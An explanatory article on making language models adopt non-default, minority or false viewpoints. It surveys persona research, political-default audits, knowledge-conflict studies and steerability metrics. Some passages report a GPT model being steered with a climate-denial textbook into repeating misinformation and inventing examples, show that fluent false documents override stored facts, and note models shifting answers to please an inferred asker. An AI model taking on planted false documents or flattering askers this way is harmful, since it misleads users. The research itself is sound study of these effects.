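# Inducing biased and minority-viewpoint personas in open-weight and proprietary language models

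## What does it mean to give a language model a viewpoint that is not its default?

A language model is a program that writes one word at a time, estimating from the text so far which word is likely to come next. Companies have built products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Someone who asks one of them about gun control, with no further instruction, usually gets a calm and methodical answer, often with certain leanings. The voice and opinions a model shows when nobody has given it another persona are its default persona.

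A persona is a described speaker, with opinions and a manner, that someone tells or trains a model to speak as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that a persona's values must stay the same even when its style changes, such as from formal writing at work to casual writing with friends. A model that calls for the abolition of prisons in one answer and abandons that view in the next has not really taken on the persona of a prison abolitionist.

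People give a model another viewpoint by writing an instruction, supplying documents for it to base its answers on, or training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning). They also use activation steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to each word.

Most of the reasons for doing this are ordinary. Novelists and game designers want villains and fools who stay in character, and survey researchers want simulated respondents who disagree with each other as real ones do. Another use is debate. In *Your Large Language Model is Secretly a Fairness Proponent*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model play four debaters over three rounds, a clerk who summarized the debate, and six jurors who voted on the summary. The same methods can serve propaganda and fraud, so someone also has to be accountable for how people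 use them.

### From many voices to one

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting how a Barack Obama speech or a web forum discussion continues requires some grasp of the people talking. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever voice the opening suggests.

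*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats base models as mixtures of speakers. The training text comes from people with particular beliefs, moods and goals, but nothing in the text labels them, so the model learns to average over everyone who might plausibly be speaking. Li and colleagues put much the same idea into a formula, which in simplified notation reads

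$$p(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\text{speaker}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{speaker}) \; p(\text{speaker})$$

Here $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{speaker})$ is how likely a given kind of speaker is to give that answer, and $p(\text{speaker})$ is the weight on that kind of speaker. In this picture, asking for a persona is an attempt to move nearly all the weight onto one speaker. The attempt can fail because the weight doesn't move or because the model never learned what that speaker would answer, and the two failures look similar in the model's answers.

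A base model can already act as a rough assistant when given examples. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, after which the model continues in the same way. Developers use post-training to make this behavior persist without such a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI did this with GPT-3.

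The OpenAI team began with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. The team hired 40 contractors for its data work and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict the rankings. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for diverging too far from its original version.

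*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a simpler method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

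RLHF and DPO aim at the same ideal result. Stripped of some notation, the formula that Rafailov and colleagues give for it is

$$p_{\text{after}}(\text{answer}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{before}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$$

The left side is the trained model's probability of giving a certain answer to a certain prompt. It is proportional (the sign $\propto$) to the probability before preference training, times an exponential factor that grows with the reward. The constant $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. The exponential is never zero. So in the ideal case preference training makes unwelcome voices rare without deleting them, and an instruction that names such a voice may still bring it back. (Real training only approximates the ideal, so this is a reason to expect some steerability and no more than that.)

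Researchers disagree about how firmly post-training fixes a model's default persona. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that post-training aims at one consistent voice and removes the base model's natural flexibility to take on whatever personality fits the context. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its default, because the three models they studied drifted away from it even when nobody had asked them to, for example in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. They also had the models play 275 roles and averaged the internal activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant sat almost at the consultants' end. In two of the three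 models, zealots and narcissists were among the roles least like the default.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) provides similar evidence. A classifier given posts and comments by agents with assigned personas picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. Some of that accuracy could come from topic rather than opinion, since a nurse persona will mention hospitals, but the classifier would be unlikely to score so far above chance if the models had lost the ability to change voice.

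### Where the default lies, and why there is one

A default persona reflects somebody's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model's persona mostly reflected the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not broader human values.

In politics, the defaults of most large assistants lean somewhat left by American standards. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on contested issues and how much they approved of AI answers, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got higher approval from the liberal side. GPT 5.4 had the widest gap, 0.72 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Grok's scores were almost equal at 0.61 and 0.60. The lean varies by issue. On school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech,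 most of the defaults got higher approval from conservatives.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a libertarian-left tendency in larger models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, but does not treat it as proof that every model has a stable ideology. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) supports that caution. It gave six models 500 strongly partisan questions from Pew surveys. With no information about the asker, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. A model's default politics thus depends partly on who seems to be asking. When asked to describe the anonymous asker, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

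*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model has to have some default position. The raw mixture of voices in a base model makes a poor adviser. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

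Makers also want their models to be predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as starting points that let people know what to expect without writing a full set of instructions, and that users and developers can override. Some defaults are easier to override than others. A hint is enough to change the tone. In an example from OpenAI (2025), a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Overriding truthfulness and objectivity takes an explicit instruction, and users and developers cannot override the hard safety rules at all. These rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company concedes that its released models do not fully follow them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character that the company wants Claude to have, and the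 company uses the document in training.

### What "biased" and "minority" can mean

People who study unusual personas use these words for at least four different things.

The simplest kind of minority viewpoint is a position that few people hold, such as the view that the state should close all prisons. But how rare a view is among people can differ from how rare it is in a model's training text or in its answers. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether a man needs to pay a bride price to marry. It said yes, citing cultural tradition, but gave a completely different view when they had it answer as a feminist activist. They call this second view a minority perspective, though in many countries most people would probably share it. The example shows a view that was missing from the model's default answer, whether or not few people hold it.

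A position can also be unusual for the speaker's group but common overall. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous when one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. Their standard example is a political liberal who wants more military spending. Such people are common in the Pew data that the team analyzed, where 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

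Then there are positions that are factually wrong, for instance that the climate is not changing. Stray and colleagues kept such questions out of their audit on purpose, because whether to tax carbon is a dispute about values and whether the climate is changing is not. A false belief need not be rare, as the misconception shared by half the population makes plain. (It can be both, of course. A flat-earther qualifies twice.)

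Finally, some personas are objectionable for their character, whatever their opinions. For example, a saboteur in a spy game who enjoys lying to his teammates may have average political views.

Evidence about one of these kinds of viewpoint may not apply to another, because each faces a different obstacle. The training data may contain little text expressing a position that few people hold. An incongruous persona contradicts a correlation between group and opinion that exists among real people and that the model has presumably learned. A false position conflicts with training for truthfulness, which has an effect. On a benchmark of truthful answering, the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. A cruel or deceitful character is more likely to trigger refusals that the model learned in training. If a model argues well for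 military spending in the voice of a liberal, that is weak evidence about whether it will deny climate change or plot against a teammate.

### Who can change what

The choice of method depends on access to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, also require an open-weight model to come with its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), a full account of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. The maker of a proprietary model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a chat window or an API, which lets other software send it requests.

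A hosted chatbot is usually more than a model. As Michaelov and colleagues stress, the provider may add a hidden system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation), filters on the output, web search or a memory of the user. Refusal training, filters and provider instructions together make up the guardrails. If a hosted chatbot declines to speak as a zealot, an outsider generally cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model's weights or from something the provider added.

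| Who | Instructions and documents in the chat | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Yes | No, or at most a box for custom instructions | No | No |
| Developer with a system prompt | Yes | Yes, subject to the provider's rules | No | No |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes | Yes, with data the provider accepts | Usually no |
| Holder of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

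Developers usually set a viewpoint through the system prompt. Bućan and colleagues replaced the default prompt with a persona of 70 to 250 words, written in the second person ("You believe..."). Anyone who has the model's weights can use any method their hardware allows, without a provider's filter, but any refusals learned in post-training remain until someone removes them through further training or steering.

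OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning of its proprietary models. According to its *Deprecations*, the company closed the platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Writing about this decision, the software vendor Tessl said business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms. Paid services also offer fine-tuning for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes one such service, from the startup Thinking Machines, for people who do not want to manage the computing infrastructure themselves.

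"Open-weight" describes what the maker has released, not how a given person accesses the model. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Thinking Machines put the full weights of its model Inkling online for download and also offered it for fine-tuning on Tinker. Bućan and colleagues accessed DeepSeek and Kimi models, whose makers publish weights, through the same kind of commercial API as GPT-5. Researchers who do this have only a developer's control over the model, and their results describe the hosted service, which may include the provider's additions.

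How researchers access a model also determines whether anyone can check their results later. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays fixed, but a company can change or retire the model behind its service. Michaelov and colleagues point out that findings on a retired model can no longer be replicated. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in its API. Anyone with a copy of Falcon-7B, the small open-weight model that a 2023 study compared with GPT-4, can still run it.

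## What did the 2023 comparison of Falcon-7B and GPT-4 find?

Badyal, Jacoby and Coady (2023) compared Falcon-7B with GPT-4 in *Intentional Biases in LLM Responses* while trying to build a climate avatar, a chatbot that would explain climate change roughly as the activist Greta Thunberg or the Canadian broadcaster David Suzuki might. They concluded that GPT-4's guardrails hinder personas with uncommon viewpoints. Falcon-7B did follow false documents more often than GPT-4 in their results, but this is weak evidence about guardrails and even weaker evidence about personas.

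### The anti-Greta

The team, at the University of Victoria in Canada, began with interviews of climate disaster survivors. The interviews covered too few topics to support a general persona, so the team added climate textbooks. They then wanted to see how far a document could shift a model away from its training, and chose *Climate at a Glance*, a textbook from the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. They called the resulting persona an "anti-Greta".

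With suitable prompting, a GPT model consistently repeated misinformation about wildfires, flooding and melting ice, and it invented false examples to support its points. Asked whether climate change affects flooding, the model answered that science did not support blaming floods on climate change alone. When the source book was instead Thunberg's *The Climate Book*, the model answered the same question by calling the evidence clear, and its tone also changed, ending with an appeal to come together as a global community.

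Badyal and colleagues still found the anti-Greta harder to build, because the textbook conflicted with much of what the model had learned in training. They suspected that OpenAI's guardrails added to the difficulty, and predicted that an open model without guardrails would take on a less common viewpoint more easily. ("Less common" here means factually wrong and at odds with most of the training text. How many people hold the view doesn't come into it.)

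### How the test worked

For the comparison, the team wrote short factual questions instead of using the anti-Greta. They put the questions to GPT-4 and Falcon-7B Instruct, the version of Falcon-7B that its developers trained to follow instructions.

High-coverage questions had answers that appear all over the training text, such as the color of the sky on a sunny day. Low-coverage questions asked about things the model had seen little or nothing of, such as events after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. The team sorted the questions with an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. If it gave the same answer however they phrased a question, they counted the question as high coverage, and if it could not answer reliably, as low coverage. (Falcon had different developers and different training data, so a question that was obscure for GPT-3.5 was not necessarily obscure for Falcon.)

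Each model answered questions with no context, with a supporting context that contained the right answer, and with a counter-context that contained a wrong one. When asked which exoplanet is the most reflective, the models received a supporting context that named LTT9779b and added that it reflects 80 percent of its star's light. The counter-context was a single sentence naming Jupiter, which is not an exoplanet.

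Badyal and colleagues used the same prompt throughout. They told the model to answer "as accurately as possible" and that it "must use the provided context" to help, then gave the context and the question. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 0.9. At that setting a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, but they reported no repeated runs.

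The researchers then rated every answer 0, 1/2 or 1 on three scales and averaged the ratings:

| Scale | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | None | Makes a sentence or paragraph incoherent | Coherent, but derails the whole answer |
| Incorrect statement | Fully correct | Nothing related to the correct answer, nothing harmful | Any false statement that someone could see as harmful |
| Accuracy | Nothing relevant to the correct answer | Somewhat accurate | Fully correct |

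For example, a model might be asked how many pennies are in a dollar, with a counter-context in which a penny is worth 1/5 of a dollar, so a dollar has 5 pennies. A model that ignores the counter-context and answers 100 gets 0 for hallucination, 0 for incorrect statements and 1 for accuracy, while a model that answers 5 gets 0 for accuracy.

Its other two scores are harder to work out because the team's examples support different scores. In one, a model cited its context and described semicolons as a kind of quotation mark, which scored 1 for hallucination and 1/2 for incorrect statements. In another, a model answered that Tiger Woods won the 2022 Masters golf tournament, which scored 0 for hallucination and 1 for incorrect statements. The team reasoned that the model had no data from 2022 and was only relaying its context. Pennies are common in the training data, so by that logic the answer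 5 counts as a hallucination.

If someone is writing a character who believes that a dollar has five pennies, 5 is the right answer, yet it gets close to the worst possible score. In this study, low accuracy with a counter-context therefore indicates successful biasing.

### The results

| Questions | Context | Falcon-7B Instruct | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High coverage | None | 100% accuracy, no hallucinations | 100% accuracy, no hallucinations |
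| High coverage | Supporting | Same as GPT-4 | Same as Falcon |
| High coverage | Counter | Accuracy down 44 points, hallucinations up 16, incorrect statements up 33 | Accuracy down 17 points, incorrect statements up 16 |
| Low coverage | None | 33% accuracy, 33% hallucinations | 50% accuracy, no hallucinations, half Falcon's rate of incorrect statements |
| Low coverage | Supporting | Accuracy doubled, to about 67% | 100% accuracy, no hallucinations or false statements |
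| Low coverage | Counter | Every answer incorrect | "Loses only 17%" |

The last cell does not make clear which score GPT-4's 17-point drop is measured from. GPT-4 ended at 83% if the drop is from its score with a supporting context, or 33% if it is from its score with no context. The lower figure makes more sense, since a document with the wrong answer is unlikely to have raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 83%.

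Badyal and colleagues found that on low-coverage questions, a true document raised GPT-4's accuracy by 50 points and Falcon's by about 33. For supporting contexts, this goes against their conclusion that Falcon was easy to steer with either sort of context and GPT-4 was not. Falcon still failed on roughly a third of the questions when the document contained the answer, so some of its errors elsewhere may come from poor reading rather than a tendency to adopt views.

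The team called its test set limited and did not report how many questions it contained. The percentages suggest very few. Every rating is a multiple of 1/2, so an average over $n$ questions must be a multiple of $1/(2n)$. The smallest set that can produce drops of 44, 33 and 17 percentage points has nine questions, and three would be enough for the low-coverage results. This is an inference, since larger sets would also fit. If the sets were that small, Falcon lost four points out of nine to the high-coverage counter-contexts, and GPT-4 lost one and a half. On the low-coverage questions, Falcon lost one point out of three and GPT-4 lost half a point (taking the lower figure for GPT-4). A second run at temperature 0.9 could easily have changed a difference that small.

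### The supervisor that wasn't there

Badyal and colleagues attributed GPT-4's resistance partly to its architecture. OpenAI had not published the design, but the researchers cited a report that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model. They described it as a group of smaller models, rumored to number eight, with a supervisor that chooses the best result. They believed that this structure helps with building guardrails and that a dense model like Falcon, which has no separate experts, lacks the supervisor. They gave Google's GLaM, with 64 experts "providing competing answers", as an extreme example of the design.

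A mixture of experts does not work like that. In the design that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced for language modeling and translation, the experts are small networks inside one layer of a larger network. At each position in the text, a gating network picks a few experts, and the layer adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

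Here $x$ is the layer's input at that position, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the gate gives that output. Most of the weights are zero, and the model skips those experts. This allows many more parameters without a matching increase in computation. The gate and the experts learn together from the same training signal.

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a gate that picks two of the 64 experts in a layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes a weighted average of their outputs to the next layer. Each token uses about 97 billion of the model's 1.2 trillion parameters. The experts produce lists of numbers partway through the computation of a single token, so the gate has no answers to compare or veto.

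Mixture-of-experts and dense models can both have guardrails, but it is hard to see which guardrail the topic of pennies would trigger. Refusals and filters mostly target harmful requests, and the team reported no refusals. Either training for truthfulness or greater knowledge may have made GPT-4 more likely to reject a false document, and this experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Documents against stored knowledge

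The fixed prompt contains instructions to be accurate and to use the context, but no persona. A model cannot fully follow both instructions when the context is false, and GPT-4 was following instructions when it answered 100 pennies. The experiment therefore measured whether a model relies on a document over what it learned in training. It did not test whether a model can keep up a character. Later comparisons, including the one by Bućan and colleagues, did give their models personas.

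Research on such conflicts was already under way in 2023. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and swapped the answer for something else. In one, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and they calculated a memorization ratio:

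$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is how often the model still gives the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. Longpre and colleagues counted all other answers separately. Badyal and colleagues' accuracy score groups them with the substitutes, so it does not show whether Falcon accepted the document or got confused.

The same research offers a simpler explanation for GPT-4's resistance, namely size. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count, but GPT-4 is surely many times larger than Falcon-7B. When Longpre and colleagues compared versions of one model with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open-weight models with false statements such as "The capital of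 Poland is London" and also found that larger models tended to keep the memorized answer. No provider's filter stood between the researchers and any of these models. (The pattern has exceptions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, found larger models more willing to update.)

Zhou and colleagues also ran a test closer to persona prompting, in which they attributed the false passage to a narrator called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". This cut the memorization ratio from 35.2% to 11.0% for GPT-3.5, and from 44.6% to 16.4% for Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model about the size of Falcon-7B. Reporting Bob's opinion differs from speaking as Bob, but the result suggests that Badyal and colleagues would have met less resistance if they had asked for somebody's view instead of the truth. The small open-weight model still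 gave memorized answers slightly more often than the large proprietary one, although the question sets differed because each model was tested only on questions it could already answer.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a likely explanation for why a textbook of false documents worked for the anti-Greta, even though GPT models resist false documents. Swapping a single name leaves an incoherent passage, such as one where London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. GPT-4 and other models often ignored such passages. Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write fluent false passages from scratch. When GPT-4 had two of these as its only evidence, it kept its original answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it chose either that answer or the false one. A textbook is much more like these fluent passages than like a bare sentence about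 Jupiter. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed the advantage of coherent text on 31 newer models. A passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim raised the probability of the false answer in all of them.

### What newer models do

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that results like these depend heavily on wording. In the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, changing the form of the question while keeping the same false statement shifted the rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. Post-training had no consistent effect. On average, it reduced reliance on memorized answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models and increased it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Badyal and colleagues compared two models with one prompt, and such a comparison could rank either model higher.

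The wording of the instruction matters just as much. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put 100 questions, each with a false one-sentence document, to five models. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they followed it essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the proportion of false answers changed as follows:

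| Model | Access | Followed the false document when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | 70.8% |

The proprietary models were no better than the open-weight ones at following the document when told to, but they were much better at ignoring it when told to. They also followed it more readily when the prompt didn't say which source to trust. In a larger run with 450 questions, GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence 98.4% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of 128 experts, accepted it only 72% of the time for the best-known facts. This is roughly the reverse of the 2023 result.

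The opposite sweeping conclusion would also be a mistake, because only two of the five models were open-weight. Many of the questions were about obscure films and books, and without a document even GPT-5.5 answered just 62% correctly. DeepSeek V3 answered about 40% correctly, so it may have deferred to the document partly because it didn't know the answers.

Newer models can still struggle to ignore a believable document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked GPT-5.2 questions with more than one defensible answer and told it to rely only on its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. One implausible passage said that a dance party carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The claim that Jupiter is an exoplanet is similarly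 implausible. The anti-Greta's answer about floods, which cited the UN's climate panel and real-world data on flood costs, was far more plausible, and that may be why the pilot biased a GPT model when the counter-contexts mostly failed.

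## How do researchers measure whether a model has adopted a viewpoint?

The 2023 comparison of Falcon-7B and GPT-4 scored answers for accuracy, so a model lost points for adopting a false view. A study of personas needs a score that goes up when the model speaks as instructed. Researchers have devised several such scores, which can give conflicting results for the same answers. Some count statements that support the requested view, some measure how far the model moves from its default persona, and others deduct points when the model breaks character.

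### Counting statements on the assigned side

Liu and colleagues built each persona from a demographic group and a stance, such as a political liberal who wants a larger military, and had every model write 50 statements per persona. GPT-4 then compared each statement with the assigned stance and its opposite, and chose the one that the statement was more likely to support. The steerability score is a simple share:

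$$\text{steerability} = \frac{\text{statements that support the assigned stance}}{\text{all statements}} \times 100\%$$

If GPT-4 matches 42 of the 50 statements to the assigned stance, the score is 84%.

A model that already agrees with the stance by default can score 100% without changing. The judge also scores only the stance, so a statement in favor of military spending counts as a success for the liberal persona even if it reads like a conservative's speech.

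To test whether the demographic half of the persona affected its statements, Liu and colleagues used two measures that Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) designed in *CoMPosT* to detect caricature. One of these, individuation, is a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the persona's statements from statements with the same stance but no demographic group. Liu and colleagues first removed giveaways such as "As a politically conservative individual". With equal numbers of each kind of statement, 50% accuracy would mean that the classifier found no detectable difference. The average accuracies were between 62% and 66%.

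Exaggeration is about how much the group takes over. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 discuss computers and electronics as a "person", it kept to the topic, but as a nonbinary person it talked mostly about identity. To put a number on this, they collected texts by the persona on no particular topic and texts on the topic by nobody in particular. The words that distinguish the two sets define an axis $V$ in an embedding space, where lists of numbers represent the meaning of texts. Exaggeration is the position of the persona's answers along that axis:

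$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{\cos(\text{answers}, V) - \cos(\text{topic only}, V)}{\cos(\text{persona only}, V) - \cos(\text{topic only}, V)}$$

The more closely a text points in the axis's direction, the higher its cosine. If the topic-only texts average 0.1, the persona-only texts 0.5 and the answers 0.2 (invented numbers), exaggeration is (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.25. A value near 1 means that the model talks about being that kind of person regardless of the question. Liu and colleagues used the stance instead of the topic.

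They also compared the statements with each other. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of statements. For entailment diversity, a second model estimates the probability that one statement in a pair contradicts the other and the probability that it implies the other. The score is the probability of contradiction minus the probability of implication, averaged over all pairs. A pair with a 10% chance of contradiction and a 60% chance of implication scores −0.5.

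The diversity measures mattered because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable model in the study, was also the least varied, with a semantic diversity of 0.19 against 0.54 for the most varied model. A sample statement in the team's form for human annotators shows how this can happen. It repeats the assigned stance on border security almost word for word, yet counts as a complete success. This may be fine for a novelist writing one stubborn character, but a survey researcher simulating respondents needs them to hold the same opinion for different reasons.

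### Distance moved and distance left

Bućan and colleagues instead measured movement in a model's political position. Their questionnaire has 70 political statements, each with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They scored the answers from −2 to 2 and converted the scores into percentages on four axes. The main analysis uses two of these axes, so a model's answers under one persona become a point on a plane. The economic axis runs from 0 (fully right) to 100 (fully left), and the society axis runs from 0 (fully traditional) to 100 (fully progressive).

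Displacement is the straight-line distance between that point and the model's point without a persona. Proximity is the distance that remains to the end of the axis that the persona aims for, so lower is closer. The following numbers are invented, and for simplicity they use the economic axis alone:

| Persona | Start | End | Displacement | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left (target 100) | 65 | 92 | 27 | 8 |
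| Hardline right (target 0) | 65 | 15 | 50 | 15 |

This model moves almost twice as far when given a right-wing persona as when given a left-wing one, but it ends closer to the left-wing target. It started left of center, so reaching the targets exactly would have required a displacement of 65 to the right and 35 to the left. Reporting only displacement would therefore make the model seem to adopt right-wing personas more readily.

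Bućan and colleagues found this reversal in their real data on the economic axis. They argued that models may have seemed easier to push rightward in earlier reports because of where they started, not because they complied more readily. This explanation does not fully account for the results on the society axis, where authoritarian personas moved the models further than libertarian ones and also left them closer to the target.

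To compare whole models, the team averaged displacement over all the personas:

$$D_m = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{c \in C^*} \left\lVert \bar{\mu}_{m,c} - \bar{\mu}_{m,\text{None}} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_{m,c}$ is the average position of model $m$ under persona $c$, $\bar{\mu}_{m,\text{None}}$ is its average position with no persona, and $C^*$ is the set of twelve personas in this study. For the two invented personas above, the mean dispersion is (27 + 50)/2, or 38.5.

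High dispersion shows that a model's position moves, regardless of whether it moves in the direction the persona describes. If a persona describes only economic views but also shifts the model's social answers, the extra movement raises the score. A model that consistently moved to the wrong corner of the plane would also score very well.

### How much room there was to move

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tried to account for the model's starting point in their measure. They gave a model a system prompt listing one or more principles, such as the importance of keeping organized and clean. Then they asked whether it would make other statements about the same trait, such as that it takes a haphazard approach to tasks. The model could answer only yes or no.

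The answers form a profile, a probability distribution between 0 (always against the trait) and 1 (always in line with it). More questions make the distribution narrower, and questions that clearly express the trait count for more. The steerability index for the positive direction is

$$\gamma^{+}_{k} = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^{+}) - W(p^{+}_{k}, \hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+}, \hat{p}^{-})}$$

where $p$ is the profile without steering, $p^{+}_{k}$ is the profile after $k$ principles, and $\hat{p}^{+}$ and $\hat{p}^{-}$ are the profiles of a model that gives every answer in the positive or the negative direction. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The index for the negative direction swaps the targets. An index below zero means that the steering backfired.

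Suppose a model starts at 0.7 on agreeableness. The numbers here are again invented, and each profile is reduced to a single point. Principles in favor of agreeableness raise the score to 0.9, and principles against it lower the score to 0.2. The positive index is then (0.3 − 0.1)/1 = 0.2, and the negative index is (0.7 − 0.2)/1 = 0.5.

The formula for the indices divides by the whole range, so a model's starting point still limits its score, although Miehling and colleagues present the indices as a uniform way to compare models with different baselines. The model in the example could never score above 0.3 in the positive direction. Dividing instead by the room available in each direction, which they call the steering capacity, would give 67% and 71%, nearly eliminating the apparent asymmetry. They found that models tend to be easier to steer in the negative direction, but they compared indices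 without this adjustment, so some of the difference may come from where the models started.

### Points off for breaking character

None of these measures would suit a novelist's villain, whose opinions may matter less than his cunning. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, introduced a benchmark called Moral RolePlay, in which a model receives a character profile and a scene and continues the story in character. Language models act as raters. They list every inconsistency with the character's traits and give each a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

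$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

Here $D$ adds up every deduction, $D_m$ is the largest one and $T$ counts the character's turns to speak. (This $D_m$ has nothing to do with the mean dispersion above.)

In one of the paper's cases, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, wants to enter a rival's tower. The raters took 4 points off the version by the open-weight model GLM-4.6 for a reckless provocation. They took 5 points off Claude Opus 4.1's version because she gave away vital information for little in return, and 3 more because she snarled with rage. Assuming she speaks four times in each version, GLM-4.6 scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2 and Claude scores 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

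Yi and colleagues added the bonus for turns because a longer dialogue has more chances to go wrong, but the bonus has no upper limit. A flawless dialogue of ten turns scores 6.5, and four extra turns cancel one lapse of severity 1. Comparing the scores of talkative and terse models therefore needs some care.

### Refusals and neutral answers

Scoring a model's refusals as neutral answers can misrepresent how far it has adopted a viewpoint. Suppose a persona would strongly agree with ten statements, but the model strongly agrees with six and refuses to discuss the other four. If strong agreement scores 2 points, the model averages 1.2 when refusals count as neutral zeros and 2 when they are left out. An average of 1.2 looks like mild agreement, although the model adopted the view fully on some questions and not at all on others. An average of 2 is also misleading unless the researchers report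 the 40% refusal rate next to it.

Bućan and colleagues found this mistake in their own work. Their original program silently entered "neutral" whenever it could not read an answer. They changed it to record refusals, empty answers and technical failures as missing and to exclude them from the averages. This moved the main results by at most 0.124 percentage points, because few answers were missing. The error would be much larger for a persona that often triggers refusals, which is when researchers most want to know what happened.

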